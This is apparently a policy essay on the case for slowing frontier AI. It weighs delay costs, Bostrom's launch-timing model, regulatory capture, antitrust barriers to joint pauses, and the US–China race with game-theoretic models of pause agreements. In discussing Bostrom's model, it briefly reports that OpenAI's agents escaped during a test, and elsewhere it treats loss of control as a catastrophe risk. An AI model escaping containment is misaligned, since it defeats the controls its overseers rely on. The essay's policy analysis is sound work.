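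That is good evidence that slow reviews can lead to deaths. But the FDA became faster mainly by hiring people, and companies still had to test their drugs before selling them. The study therefore supports giving an AI licensing agency enough staff, but is much weaker evidence on whether to have one. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat found in 2019 that the FDA's usual standard of evidence was too strict for some of the deadliest diseases and too lenient for some milder ones. Similarly, a single waiting period for every use of AI would probably be too long for some uses and too short for others.

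The comparison between drugs and AI has serious limits. A drug mainly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. Researchers can test a drug in a controlled trial, but they can't run one on losing control of AI. Delaying one drug also rarely delays the next, whereas keeping a model out of AI research can delay all its successors. Most importantly, Philipson and colleagues could count the harm from the drugs that failed, but nobody can use AI's record so far to measure the harm from a disaster that hasn't happened.

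### A break-even calculation

A delay pays if

fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm > benefits postponed

Suppose AI would bring benefits of $100 billion in its first year, and a possible harm would cost $1 trillion. A one-year delay loses the $100 billion, so it has to lower the chance of the harm by more than 10 percentage points. If the harm is permanent and costs $1 trillion every year, it is worth about 20 times as much at a discount rate of 5%, and a fall of half a percentage point is enough. (For simplicity, the delay changes the chance of the harm but not its date.)

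A one-year delay can cost society much more than the first year's benefits. Suppose AI's annual benefits start at $100 billion and grow by $100 billion a year until they reach $1 trillion. If adoption catches up after the delay, because late adopters go straight to the best model, society loses only the first $100 billion. But if every stage of adoption comes a year late, society loses $100 billion in each of the first ten years, which is worth about $800 billion today.

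| Fall in probability needed to justify a one-year delay | Harm lasts one year | Harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption catches up afterwards | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| Every stage comes a year late | about 80 points | about 4 points |

A one-year delay that halved a 5% chance of harm would reduce that chance by 2.5 percentage points. That reduction would justify the delay only if the harm were permanent and adoption later caught up. If the harm were ten times as large, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large. But however large the harm, a delay is justified only if something lowers the risk in the meantime.

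Delay postpones benefits, including AI services and anything they would have led to, such as new drugs. Gan estimates that customers would go without between 4% and 13% of the AI services over five years under the pauses he studies. Some of these losses are permanent, because a patient who dies during the delay can't benefit from a later cure.

### Counting only the people alive today

Bostrom bases his argument on those patients. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery on someone who will otherwise die of heart disease. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves those of future generations for later work.

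People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

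That compares launching at once with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk by a constant proportion each year. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting as long as

*r* × *p* > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

where *p* is the current chance of catastrophe, *r* is the yearly rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ is today's yearly risk of death (2.5%), and *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch (0.07%). Roughly speaking, another year of research has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than people's ordinary chance of dying that year.

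*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays for a range of cases, including these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

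The longest delays tend to be justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished. Even the longest delays can leave a lot of danger. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula favors launching after eight months, when the chance that AI kills everyone is still almost 19%.

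The best delay depends much more on the size of the promised benefit than on how quickly people receive it. If superintelligence raised life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400, the best delay in that example would be almost 11 years instead of eight months. If the new medicine took 20 years to reach people after the launch, the best delay would rise only to about ten months. Doubting that AI will make people live for centuries is therefore a better reason to reject Bostrom's short delays than expecting the medicine to reach people slowly.

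The results also change if people care less about the distant future. In the simple model, with a 50% risk and no progress on safety, the best choice is to launch at once, but it becomes never to launch if Bostrom discounts future years of life at 3% a year. He also finds that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, so no single date is best for everyone.

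In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The strongest reason to resist Bostrom's conclusion is probably that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom notes that his earlier work took those generations into account and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

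In his more detailed model, the best policy also includes a limit, though a late one. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he recommends developing it quickly and then pausing before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). If such a system existed today with a 20% risk, the best pause in two of his scenarios would be about 1.3 years. This is an argument for limiting release and adoption but against limiting training. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is better, because Gan assumes safety research on weaker models is just as productive.

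In Bostrom's model, all the risk of an AI catastrophe comes at launch. But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and a more capable system could do far more damage while researchers were studying it. Including that risk in the model would make a late pause less attractive.

Bostrom doesn't treat his results as a policy recommendation. A government's pause could come too early and make people less willing to accept another, or it could last long after the reasons for it had gone. He finds it more attractive for the leading company to use up its lead on safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts any lead today at only a few months, so such a pause would probably end well before the 1.3 years were over.

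## The objection that limits protect large firms and concentrate power

A rule that slows AI can also change who gets to build it. If only the largest companies can afford to comply, they will face fewer rivals, and the agency that enforces the rule will have power over all of those companies. Some people who take AI's dangers seriously oppose strict limits for this reason.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator into protecting the industry instead of the public. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, suggests in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that brand-name drug companies, for example, could design an approval process for generic drugs so expensive that none ever reached the market.

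### How a limit could protect the leaders

Some compliance costs are about the same for large and small companies. If tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion and 40% for one with revenue of $50 million.

A limit on training can also preserve the leading company's advantage. Suppose the leader's largest training run uses 100 units of compute and a challenger's uses 25. If the government lets each company increase its own runs by 50% a year, the leader can always keep its runs four times as large. If the government instead sets one ceiling for everybody, at 100 units rising by 50% a year, the leader is slowed just as much, but a challenger that can afford to triple its runs each year will catch up in two years, at 225 units.

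Requiring a licence to release a model could protect the leading firms. The White House official Ryan Baasch counted at least five frontier laboratories in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If each submitted one model a year to an agency that could examine only four, a queue would form before any newcomer applied. While they waited, established companies would keep earning from products already on sale, which a newcomer wouldn't have.

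Restricting open-weight models would help sellers of closed models most directly. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that businesses using open models would end up buying access from a company like Anthropic. There is a safety reason to be stricter with open weights, because developers can't withdraw them after release, but the rule would still send customers to the companies that asked for it.

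A cap on adoption might instead favor new firms over established ones. If employers could automate only a tenth of their customer-service jobs each year, a start-up with no such staff could use AI from its first day, while older firms would have to phase it in. The older firms would presumably lobby to remove that advantage.

### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*).

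The dispute grew in June 2026, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. Miller objected that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with rules written for a company of Anthropic's size. In August, Amodei defended Anthropic's approach in a post on X after the investor Gavin Baker criticized him on a podcast. Sacks responded that a "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting for approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The DMV is the office where Americans queue for driving licenses.

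Amodei had written in his post that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He pointed to SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, below which he said companies were exempt, though some of the law's lighter duties apply to any company that trains a large enough model. Anthropic has also asked for tougher tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. In its preferred version of pacing, only companies with the very best models would have to slow down, so challengers could catch up.

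A draft federal bill from June 2026 would also have applied mainly to frontier developers and would not have directly covered most companies that deploy AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

Thresholds answer much of Miller's objection. If a rule covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, a $20 million compliance cost is less than 4% of any covered company's revenue, and the ten-person start-up pays nothing. Frontier work is also already expensive. Miller mentions billion-dollar training budgets, and $20 million would add 2% to a budget of that size.

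But exempting challengers makes a limit less safe. A company that catches up without restrictions will eventually have models as dangerous as the leader's, and it may be less careful with them. A common ceiling lets challengers grow freely until they reach it, then applies to them too. The ceiling still needs regular review, since a small company with better algorithms might build a dangerous model with far less compute.

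Kahn concedes that restaurant chains comply with regulations more easily than small restaurants do, but he notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison rather favors his argument, because opening a restaurant costs much less than training a frontier model. His other example, the car industry, is more like AI. It is fairly concentrated, but he says regulation isn't the main reason.

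Industry influence can also prevent rules. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a case from May 2026. The absence of a limit therefore does not prove that the government is acting independently of the industry.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine each of its proposals separately. The charge of regulatory capture is fairly strong against costly approval processes and restrictions on open weights. It is much weaker against a ceiling on the largest training runs that applies to every company, because this would constrain the leading companies most.

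### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

If the companies want to slow down, they could in principle agree to do so without new regulation, but antitrust law makes this difficult. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But courts condemn a few types whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are a classic example. A joint pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it the same way.

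Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety as one. In 1978, engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called their defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that.

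He applies the law to a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement between the companies is much riskier. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Companies need firm commitments, notifications and penalties to make a pause work, but a plaintiff could use these to prove they had formed a cartel.

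On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun working together several weeks earlier.

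The plaintiffs argue that this sequence shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They want three times their losses and a court order against the companies. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and because of the engineers' case they may not need to. Executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily made a deal, so the plaintiffs could easily lose. But the lawsuit gives companies another reason to avoid discussing a slowdown with each other.

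### Sacks's refusal and what the law would require

Days before the lawsuit, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down but to stop asking for anything in return. He was no longer AI czar by then, but he chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected both an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would override product liability. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and he thought liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies.

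That advice has a legal problem. Anthropic can decide alone not to build something, but if it agrees with OpenAI that neither will, the agreement looks a lot like the output restriction Felstead describes. Sacks evidently thinks the companies don't need a waiver. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller partly supports him in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, saying that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But sharing safety research is much easier to defend than slowing down together. Liability also does little about harms too large for a company to pay for.

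Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, was also skeptical of a waiver. Giving his personal opinion, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, and that the regulations would keep out challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The combination is worrying because an exemption lets the leading companies coordinate and the regulations stop anyone else from competing with them.

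Congress could still pass an antitrust exemption. Senators tried to add a narrow one to the annual defense bill in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and one recalled that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The most common view was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from official guidance. For example, a company could ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan.

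Guidance would give limited protection. A letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing, so it wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit.

Felstead argues that a law requiring companies to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal duty isn't conspiring with its rivals. The companies wouldn't have to negotiate with each other, and they wouldn't need the exemption that Ferguson distrusts. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to prefer a government limit to a voluntary one, as long as the leading companies don't write the law.

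### The danger of giving the state this power

An official who can delay every company's model can also delay one company's model for longer than the rest. The leading US companies are so close together that a three-month delay could decide which of them is ahead.

After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, industry representatives told Politico that they were afraid to press the White House for clearer rules. The Next Web (2026) reports that companies feared export controls or other retaliation if they lobbied too hard. This fear can keep companies from objecting to a bad decision, whether or not the government would retaliate.

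How much an official can favor one company depends on how much choice the law leaves. When the law makes every model wait exactly 30 days, the official can't offer any company a shorter wait. An official who can set the wait anywhere from zero to 90 days can put one company three months behind another and justify the delay as caution.

However, equal rules can be crude. A compute ceiling, for example, treats safe and dangerous models alike. Legislators can also use a rule that looks neutral to hurt one company, for instance by setting the ceiling just below the size of a training run that company has planned. The hazard ceiling in Gan's model is better targeted because it depends on how dangerous a model is, but estimates of the danger vary so much that an assessor could defend almost any decision.

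Amodei's June proposal would also rely on judgment, because the government could block a release based on outside tests. He would limit this power to the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. He also wants safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). In his August reply, Amodei argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than a mob would.

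Courts do this partly because judges are independent and must give reasons that a higher court can review. An agency whose head the president can fire offers less protection. Legislators could reduce the risk by using fixed rules for anything officials can count, such as compute or days of waiting. Assessors would then judge only exceptions, giving written reasons and allowing a quick appeal.

Control over compute would give the state even more power than control over releases. AI chips have many uses, so inspectors may have to look at what people are doing with them. The tight controls on uranium, to which AI chips are sometimes compared, can be less intrusive. Uranium is used mainly for weapons and electricity, and a government can inspect a nuclear power station without monitoring everyone who uses its electricity. A government that wanted to stay in power could use chip controls to deny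 computing to opponents. A permanent dictatorship would also be an irreversible harm, so anyone who proposes strict control of compute to prevent a catastrophe has to count that risk.

A cap on only the largest training runs would need much less surveillance, because few data centers can carry them out. The cap would become more intrusive if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on fewer chips and the government lowered the threshold in response.

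Governments might also exempt themselves. Kahn mentions that the US could exempt models developed for national security, though he thinks this would probably be a bad idea. That exemption could leave the military and intelligence agencies with the most capable AI in the country.

These dangers remain even if no limit is passed, since the government acted against Anthropic in June without any statute on AI licensing. A well-written law could narrow what officials may do, if courts are willing to enforce it.

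### Who should decide the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that company heads shouldn't decide how fast AI develops, even if they mean well. He believes Amodei is sincere, and agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also doubts that outside evaluators can restrain a company that has invited them in. Banks have supervisors because the government requires them. Without that backing, he thinks, evaluators would resemble Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

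Karpf's claim that all the proposals benefit Anthropic is too strong. He says himself that Anthropic is winning the race, and a rule that slowed only the best models would hurt the leader most. Such a rule would help Anthropic only if it also kept rivals from catching up.

Karpf's broader argument is a good one against voluntary pacing, and it supports government enforcement, but it doesn't show that the government should cap the speed of AI. He also cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who thinks the commission could enforce the rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

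Some critics see the speed of AI deployment as only part of the problem. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* calls for "reclaiming agency over the trajectory for AI", partly through worker organizing. A rate limit would do little to advance that goal if the same companies still chose what to build.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* argues that markets and civil society give people more of what they want than central decisions do, because individuals and communities can make different choices. On this view, the government should decide only questions that need a single answer for everyone.

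That principle counts against many limits on adoption, because one family can use an AI tutor while its neighbors don't. A worker has less choice when an employer automates the job. But nobody can opt out of a loss of control over AI, so by the Alliance's own principle, the public should decide the pace of frontier development.

The poll in which most US voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly is some evidence that people want a slower pace. It doesn't show whether they would accept the drawbacks of a cap on training, or prefer a limit on layoffs. A legislature could weigh these choices openly and change its mind later. The public can't make a group of executives do either. A legislature might also decide against any limit, and that would be just as democratic. People in other countries would have no vote in the decision, though they could suffer from the same catastrophe.

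## The objection that a rival country would not slow down

A government can limit only the companies within its reach. If the US stopped its companies from training stronger models for three years while China carried on, Chinese companies would probably have the best ones. The US would lose military and commercial advantages, and a careless developer in China could still cause a catastrophe that harmed Americans. This is one reason Amodei rejects a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

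Gan's later papers show that a foreign rival might leave little time for a slowdown. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three laboratories that race through the dangerous period after the Automated Coder in 18 months. The best pace for the three together would take 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival that keeps racing, and it overtakes the three laboratories after about 14 months if they move at the slower pace.

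### Building AI and putting it to use

Countries can race to build the most capable model or to put AI to use in firms, hospitals and armies. A limit on training, or on the use of AI inside the laboratories that develop it, slows the race to build models. A limit on adoption slows the race to use AI, and it affects model-building only by reducing the revenue AI companies can spend on new models.

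Most of the gains and losses from adopting AI slowly stay within a country's borders. If a slower pace keeps a million British workers from giving up on work, Britain benefits whatever China does. A government can therefore choose its own pace of adoption, as India's Economic Survey proposes, without waiting for a treaty. The main exceptions are the armed forces and exporters, who could lose customers to foreign firms that use more AI.

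A country that adopts late can also catch up by buying the best model then on sale, but one that falls behind in building models may have to buy them from a rival, which could refuse to sell. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to China's most capable models. The objection is therefore much stronger against limits on training and laboratory use than against limits on adoption.

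### How long the American lead would last

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate, based on their own judgment, that the US leads China in raw capability by four to eight months. They also judge that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress depends on American work.

Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts how many days open-weight models take to match scores that the best closed models reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), estimates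 that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October.

These three figures are imperfect measures of the gap between the countries. A Chinese company may have a better model that it hasn't released, which would make the real gap smaller, but American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, which makes the gap larger.

If the rival copies nothing, the US can halt for as long as its lead. If the rival has been copying, the US can halt for longer, because copying slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. For a rival that was keeping pace before the halt, Gan's simplest formula amounts to

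longest halt = lead × −ln(1 − *d*) / *d*

where *d* is the share of the rival's progress that came from copying. When *d* is 0.8, the longest halt is about twice the lead, which fits a lead of six months and a year to catch up.

| Estimate | Gap | Longest halt if the rival copies nothing | Longest halt if *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, US and China | 4–8 months | 4–8 months | 8–16 months |
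| Raschka, best closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Mozilla, closed and open models | 4.4 months | 4.4 months | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 6–7 months | 12–14 months |

The 12-month deadline in Gan's model of safeguards would fit within the US lead on some of these estimates and be far too long on others. Milder limits use up less of the lead. With a six-month lead and no copying, the US could work at half speed for a year before China caught up. Going by Lifland's estimate, if every American company adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait, the US would lose about two weeks of its lead by the time AI research was fully automated. A 30-day hold on release would shorten Raschka's figure by a month without changing who was ahead in the laboratory.

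China has much less computing power than the US. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the Chinese center's capacity doubled every six months, it would reach Colossus 2's present capacity in 23 months. This doesn't mean the US has a 23-month lead, because companies can use several sites and Chinese models are already close behind. But a shortage of chips would matter more during a long US halt, when Chinese companies would have to rely on their own research.

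### Copying, theft and speeding up again

Supporters of a limit reply that slowing the leader also slows its followers. Chinese companies can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, or use methods that American researchers discovered. If American models stop improving, Chinese companies will soon have less to copy. In Gan's main example, 81% of the rival's progress initially comes from copying, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace.

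This reply is plausible, but Gan chose those numbers to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, so they can't confirm it. Nobody seems to have measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. If the share is half and the lead is three months, the US could halt for only about four months.

The effect on rivals also depends on the kind of limit. Withholding a model from release keeps it away from companies that would distill it. The AI Futures Project's nine-month wait applies only to AI research, so the model could already be on sale. Foreign laboratories could then use it for research before its developer did, unless the seller could keep them out.

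Copying is also a reason to improve security, whether or not governments limit deployment. Gan finds that halving the rate of copying would extend the time the rival needs to catch up from 12 months to about 15. Slowing the rival's own research by a quarter, as chip export restrictions might do, would extend it to 13.5 months.

The case for racing is weaker if China can steal American models. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government, so China might get new capabilities soon after the US did. Suppose China is six months behind but can steal a finished model within a month. Racing then gives the US a lead of one month. If the US instead spent three months securing its laboratories, and this stopped the thefts, it would still be about three months ahead. The delay helps only if companies use it to improve their security.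 Theft would also matter less if China lacked enough chips to run a stolen model widely, which may be the case.

The AI Futures Project also argues that the US could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. The US would have to notice in time and have staff and chips ready. If noticing took two months and restarting took one, those delays would use up all of a three-month lead. A hurried restart would also leave less time to check each new model. Speeding up again is a realistic option if China needs a year to catch up, but not if it needs three months.

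### Whether the danger arrives anyway

In Gan's main example, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the US pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, even though China keeps going. Both figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defense. If it can't, the chance is 99% when both race and 94% when the US pauses, so the pause barely lowers the risk.

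Sharing safety research could change that. Suppose the first country to finish can't protect the other, but China adopts half of the progress the US makes on safety. The chance of a catastrophe is 94% if the US doesn't pause, or if it pauses without sharing its research. If it pauses and shares, the chance falls to 47%. The US could publish safety findings without a treaty, although some of them might also help China build more capable models.

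Some limits could make things worse. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the danger from American laboratories alone from 75% to 65%, but raises the combined danger from the US and China from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the US most near the end, when models are most dangerous, so China catches up and both countries run those models for longer. A rule allowing only older models in AI research has the same problem and raises the combined danger to 87%.

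By contrast, requiring American companies to spend 5% of their compute on capability research, 25% on safety and the rest on customers lowers it to 41%. These three results again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere. They also start from the AI Futures Project's 75%, so the ranking of the policies is more useful than the percentages.

### Why both countries may race

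If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance of a catastrophe in the same example is 27%, hardly lower than when the US pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer, and a 24-month pause lowers the chance to 7%. Both countries could want a pause that long and still fail to achieve it.

Gan illustrates the problem with a simple two-country game. Each country values its survival at 1 and control of the most advanced AI at 4. They share control equally unless only one advances, which gives that country all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

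- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- If both advance, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- A country that pauses alone gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

In the table, the American payoff comes first.

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **US advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

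The US does better by advancing whether China pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). China faces the same choice, so both advance and each gets 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would each get if both paused.

If advancing alone were more dangerous, the temptation would disappear. At a 40% chance of catastrophe, a country that advanced alone would get 2.2, less than the 2.5 from a joint pause. But a country that paused alone would get only 0.4, compared with 1.0 if it raced too. Each would want to pause only if it was at least two-thirds sure that the other would, so governments that agree about the danger could still race because they don't trust each other.

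The game leaves out the benefits that a pause would postpone. If these were worth more than 1.5 to each country, both would prefer racing to a joint pause, so they would have no reason to agree to one.

Inspections could make a joint pause stable. If a country caught advancing in secret would face a race because the other country would restart, a 32% chance of getting caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. That could deter a government that weighed the odds this way, but a secret advance would still have a 68% chance of succeeding.

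Deterrence becomes harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret program could advance faster the later it started. In the example, China would need 12 months to overtake the paused US if it started a secret program when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started two years later. Inspectors would therefore have less time to catch the program, and after about 19 months the necessary inspections cost more than an agreement is worth. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause.

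An agreement is also harder to reach between equals. A rival that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, and did not need to copy, would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, so the 19 months is only an illustration. But more chips do make a secret program faster, which is a good reason to negotiate while one country still has far more of them.

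In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American efforts to win could provoke it into doing so. They also warn that the US could lose such a race, that fear of a sudden shift in power could start a war, and that either country could lose control of its AI. Their argument is a good reason for the US to find out what China intends before assuming the worst. But intentions can change quickly, and Chinese companies are already close enough behind to be a threat if that happens.

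### What the US and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials are discussing AI safety, but neither government has promised to slow down. They held talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the talks as a mismatch because the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another official AI dialogue. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one.

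During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold the next round of their AI dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

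An incident channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese company during a test. The US could explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The channel also can't show whether the other side is secretly training a stronger model.

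Rivalry still limits what the two governments will accept. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), the US tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Those restrictions may extend the American lead, but they could also make China less willing to accept a limit that preserves it.

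### Limits in stages

Rivals have accepted limits on weapons more readily when the limits took effect gradually. New START, signed in 2010, gave the US and Russia seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The online essay *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes something similar for AI. Each laboratory would wait a minimum time between frontier releases, and that minimum would grow by about two weeks after every release until it reached perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. If one cheated, the others could shorten their waits.

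A limit on release alone would be easy to check because release dates are public. It might slow copying and give society more time to adjust to each model, but it would do little to prevent a loss of control inside a laboratory.

A staged limit on training would address that danger more directly but would be harder to verify. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Inspectors who saw how a laboratory trained its models could also learn methods worth copying. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security.

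Arms control also depends on having time to respond to cheating. An American assessment of START, the earlier treaty on strategic weapons, considered whether the US could collect the necessary information, judge how much a violation mattered and take countermeasures in time. With AI, that time would shrink as both countries added chips. Gan suggests either a detection standard that tightens over time or an earlier date for restarting development. In his example, monitoring after two years has to be about twice as intensive as at the start.

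## How a limit could be designed and enforced

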